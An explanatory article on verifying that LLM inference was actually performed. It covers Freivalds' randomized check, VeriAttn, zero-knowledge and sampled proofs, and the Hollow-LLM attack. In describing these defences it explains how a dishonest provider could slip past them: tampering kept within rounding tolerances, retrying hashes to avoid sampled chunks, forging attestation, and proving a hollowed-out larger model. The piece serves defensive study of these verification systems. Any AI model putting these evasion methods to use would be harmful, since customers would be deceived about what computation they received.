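Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications of individual numbers, while the test takes 3n². When n = 4,096, the ordinary method takes about 1,365 times as many multiplications as the test.

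Here is an example, with semicolons separating the rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50].

The GPU returns C = [19 22; 43 51], in which the last entry is wrong. If the entries of r are 0 or 1, there are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
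| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

The test misses the error half the time, and it never does worse than this on larger matrices. If C is wrong in column j of some row, then for any choice of the other entries of r, at most one of the two values of rⱼ can make the errors in that row cancel. After k rounds with independent vectors, the probability of missing the error is therefore at most

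(1/2)ᵏ,

which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds. The GPU must not learn r before it returns C. If an attacker knew that r was (1, 0), they could change anything in the second column undetected.

### VeriAttn: a CPU that checks the GPU

Earlier systems ran this test in a CPU TEE next to an ordinary GPU. The GPU multiplied the matrices, while the TEE checked the products and did the remaining operations. This works poorly for attention. With a prompt of 6,000 tokens, each attention head produces a table of 36 million scores. The GPU has to send this table to the TEE for the softmax (the step that turns scores into weights adding up to 1), and the TEE has to send the result back.

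VeriAttn, which Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, leaves nearly all of the attention computation on the GPU. The TEE checks the results and does the final division. The GPU works in floating-point arithmetic, so even an honest product differs slightly from the exact one. The TEE therefore fills its secret vector with random numbers from a bell curve and accepts any difference up to a tolerance ε. If σ is the size of the error in the worst row, the probability that k rounds all miss it is at most

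(2Φ(ε/σ) − 1)ᵏ,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. With the ten rounds that Chen and colleagues used, the bound is about one in 100 billion for an error ten times the tolerance, 2% for an error equal to it, and 63% for an error half its size.

Freivalds' test doesn't work for the exponentials in the softmax, so VeriAttn uses the fact that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The TEE gives each score sᵢ a secret whole-number weight aᵢ. If the GPU returned yᵢ as the exponential of sᵢ, the TEE tests whether

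log(y₁^a₁ × y₂^a₂ × …) = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …

within a tolerance. This takes one logarithm per row instead of thousands of exponentials. The weights prevent errors from cancelling. For scores of 1 and 2, a GPU that doubled the first exponential and halved the second would leave their plain product unchanged. With weights of 3 and 5, the right side is 13 and the left side about 11.6.

Chen and colleagues tested VeriAttn on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using a TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H20 GPU. With 6,000-token prompts, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.60 to 3.38 times as fast as the earlier division of work, and 3.14 to 5.19 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE. For 10,000-token answers, it generated tokens 3.86 to 5.42 times as fast as the earlier division of work. The tests did not compare VeriAttn with ordinary GPU serving, so they don't show how much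 speed a commercial service would lose by using it.

In tests, the checks caught all 4,000 corrupted results and rejected none of 4,000 honest ones. But the corruptions were random changes of at least 1% to individual numbers. A careful attacker would make smaller changes, which the TEE would accept as rounding, and aim them at positions where two tokens have nearly equal scores. Chen and colleagues showed that ordinary rounding left the chosen token unchanged at every position they tested, but they didn't test rounding errors chosen by an attacker.

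VeriAttn lets a service use any GPU and doesn't need confidential mode. Its checks still depend on the CPU's TEE, the attested program inside it and the secrecy of the random vectors. An operator who can forge CPU attestation, as in the DDRop attack, can claim to have run the checks without running them. The tolerance is also specific to one implementation, like DiFR's baselines, because the researchers set it at twice the largest difference they saw in honest 16-bit runs.

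### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof removes the need for a TEE. The server writes the model's computation as equations over whole numbers modulo a large prime, and proves that it knows intermediate values that satisfy them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main techniques. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, and the sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a sum of 1,024 terms to ten short rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number and the server replies with a simple formula. A server that claims a false sum will almost certainly fail. For functions such as the softmax's exponential, the server proves that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also hides the weights from the verifier.

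Verification takes milliseconds to seconds, but proving is slow because the server has to account for every intermediate value in arithmetic that AI chips were not built for. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that ZKML, an early system, took 67 minutes for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In 2024, zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues report that by 2026 a system called DeepProve could prove 174 GPT-2 tokens per minute.

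The company Attestable claims to have gone much further, running the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 53 tokens per second on one H100. This figure comes from the company's blog, and nobody has independently reviewed it. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable calls its results alpha and currently limits the context to 16,000 tokens.

### Why the server must commit first

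A service can also save computation by proving only part of each run. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, split a run into chunks, most of them half a transformer layer, and let the verifier choose which chunks the server must prove. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the protocol commercially. Their prototype does not hide the weights.

The order of the steps is essential:

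1. The server runs the model and commits to the numbers at every boundary between chunks. A commitment is a short fingerprint that prevents the server from changing the numbers later.
2. The verifier randomly chooses some chunks.
3. The server proves that each chosen chunk turns its committed input into its committed output. It always proves the chunks at the two ends as well, which tie the run to the prompt and the answer.

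If the server knew the choice first, it could compute those chunks correctly and invent the rest.

Many proof systems replace the verifier's random choice with a hash of the commitments, so the two sides need not exchange messages. This is safe in a full proof because each attempt to cheat has a negligible chance of success. With sampling, a server can invent a boundary, compute the hash, see which chunks the hash selects, and try again if they include a false one. On GPT-2, each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds. With 3 of 25 chunks sampled, a server with two false chunks needed 1.35 attempts on average.

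The choice therefore has to depend on randomness that is revealed only after a party outside the server has recorded the server's commitments. That party must accept only one set of commitments per request, or the server could register many and later use whichever set escaped detection. Lim and Yong's software accepts outside randomness, but they have not built the recording service, and their performance tests used neither outside randomness nor a recording service.

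### How much a sample detects

The chance that a sample includes a false chunk follows the same formula as one round of AttestLLM's random layer checks. Lim and Yong split Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks. The server always proves 2 of them, and they sampled 3 of the other 161. A single false chunk among those 161 has a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of being caught. Sampling 20 chunks would raise this to 12.4%, and reaching 95% would take 153, which is nearly a full proof.

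Sampling is much better at catching a provider that skips work to save money than an attacker who changes one answer. If the provider skipped 80 chunks, all 80 would be false, and a sample of 3 would catch it about 87.5% of the time. The attacker needs only one false chunk near the end of the run and would escape 98% of the time. Repeated audits help only if the attacker repeats the tampering, and Lim and Yong calculate that it would take 160 audits to reach a 95% chance of detection. A customer who fears a compromised host should therefore ask for a full proof of any answer that matters.

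### Costs from GPT-2 to 70 billion parameters

| Model | Chunks proved | Running the model | Committing and proving | Verifying | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 5 of 27 | 6.7 s | 28 s | 0.16 s | 916 KiB |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 7 of 47 | 88 s | 277 s | 1.7 s | 1.77 MiB |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 47 of 47 | 88 s | 1,256 s | 17.7 s | 25.98 MiB |
| Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 | 48,706 s | 1,259 s | 46.3 s | 4.34 MiB |

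The rows come from different machines and mostly from single runs, so they don't form a precise scaling curve. The 70B run used a context of only eight tokens. Running the model took 13.5 hours, far longer than proving the five chunks, because the prototype used slow, single-threaded integer arithmetic. Preparing the model took another 5.4 hours, though an operator does that only once per version.

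The proving time depends much more on the weights than on the number of tokens, so Lim and Yong also put several requests into one proof. Twelve short TinyLlama requests took 182 seconds together, or about 15 seconds each, compared with 99 seconds for one request alone. All twelve share one random sample, so a cheating server faces one chance of detection instead of twelve.

### The version of the model that a proof covers

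Even a full proof covers only one encoding of the model. In the provers that Xia and colleagues measured, developers converted the weights and activations to integers or fixed-point numbers. Commercial services usually run floating-point kernels on GPUs, so a proof of the converted model does not cover the implementation in production, even if both started from the same weights.

The two versions can behave very differently. Developers calibrate the integer version by running sample text through the model and recording the range of values at each stage. In Lim and Yong's first attempt with TinyLlama, this procedure squeezed the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) into 12 bits, and the model wrote nonsense. Keeping it at about 24 bits repaired the output. They measured how often each version chose the same next token as the original, when both continued the original's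 text:

| Calibration | Same token as the floating-point model |
|---|---|
| 12-bit residual stream, one random sequence | 16% |
| 24-bit residual stream, one random sequence | 89% |
| 24-bit residual stream, 32 random sequences | 87% |
| 24-bit residual stream, 32 sequences of real text | 91% |
| 24-bit residual stream, real text, extreme values clipped | 3% |

These percentages come from only 16 prompts, so the small differences between the middle rows mean little. On a larger test of 334,705 positions, agreement was 84.8% after calibrating on real text and 84.9% after calibrating on random tokens. The treatment of large values therefore mattered far more than the choice of sample text. The repaired version still chose a different token at roughly one position in seven, and its perplexity rose from 11.94 to 12.95. A server could produce a valid proof for any of the five versions in the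 table. Lim and Yong have not measured the fidelity of their 70B version.

A hash of the weights does not distinguish these versions. Lim and Yong say that a registry of approved models must authenticate:

- the full model configuration, including normalisation parameters and how the software interprets the model's graph;
- the tokenizer version and any other preparation of the input;
- the calibration data and the number scales it produced;
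- the rule for choosing tokens;
- the version of the proof software and the data that the verifier uses to check proofs;
- the public parameters of the commitment scheme, because whoever generates them may keep a secret that lets them forge proofs;
- a fidelity report for the exact layout, since packing several requests into one run can change the rounding.

As with Vosti's proof, someone has to check that the equations describe the intended model. The prototype's equations also allow a small range of results in its normalisation steps. Lim and Yong cite work by Or Zamir showing that, in specially constructed networks, small permitted errors in each layer can steer the final output. The same concern applies to VeriAttn's tolerances.

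If a provider serves answers from its fast floating-point engine and later proves an integer replay, the proof covers only the replay, and a verifier must still decide how far the served answer could differ from it. To spare the verifier that decision, the provider must serve the proved integer version. Customers should accept that version only if it is fast enough and they have seen its fidelity report. Integer arithmetic also did not guarantee repeatability in practice. When Lim and Yong reran fixed inputs on a GPU, 4 of 20 comparisons showed a difference.

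### Hollow-LLM: a valid proof for a smaller model

A proof can also mislead customers when the provider publishes a model's architecture, such as the number and width of its layers, but commits to weights that it keeps secret. In *Hollow-LLM Attack*, Gong, Liu and Li (2026) show that the provider can fill a large declared architecture with weights that reproduce a much smaller model. The provider can then serve customers from the small model and produce valid proofs for the large one.

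The proof stays valid because it establishes only that some weights match the commitment and that, with those weights, the declared architecture turns this prompt into this answer. Weights that leave a layer's input unchanged also satisfy the equations, just as 7 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 7 is a correct product even though multiplying by the ones changes nothing. The provider knows which parts have no effect and skips them when it answers customers. Gong and colleagues stress that the cryptography is sound, and that the error is to treat a proof of correctness as evidence of how much computation the provider did.

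Hollow-LLM tested this with a 6-layer model inside a declared architecture with 12 layers and twice the width. An honest model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long to process a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate each token. The hollow model answered at the small model's speed, and its proofs were the same size as the honest model's and took about as long to produce. Proving costs far more than serving, so a provider would save very little if it had to prove every answer, and the attack is worthwhile only if customers request proofs only occasionally.

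Reviewers for the IEEE security conference that accepted the paper doubted the incentive for the attack. Customers mostly judge a model by its answers, so they might notice a large exaggeration, and a small one might save little. The objection is fair where customers can easily compare quality. The attack is more worrying where prices or rules depend on the number of parameters. It does not work for models with public weights if the verifier checks that the commitment matches them.

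Gong and colleagues discuss three defences, none of them complete:

- The provider could prove that its weight matrices are not mostly zeros. This adds considerable cost, and an attacker might find non-zero weights that do equally little.
- Auditors could send difficult prompts, switch off parts of the model to see whether its answers change, or measure how varied the answers are. This makes cheating riskier but cannot rule it out.
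- The provider could run the model in a CPU and GPU TEE. This brings back the dependence on hardware that the proof was meant to remove.

A TEE would also solve only part of the problem. If an attested engine performed every declared operation, the provider would no longer save anything, but customers would still get the small model's answers. Imamura's attestable auditor could certify a benchmark score tied to the committed weights, which would be more informative for customers who care about quality.
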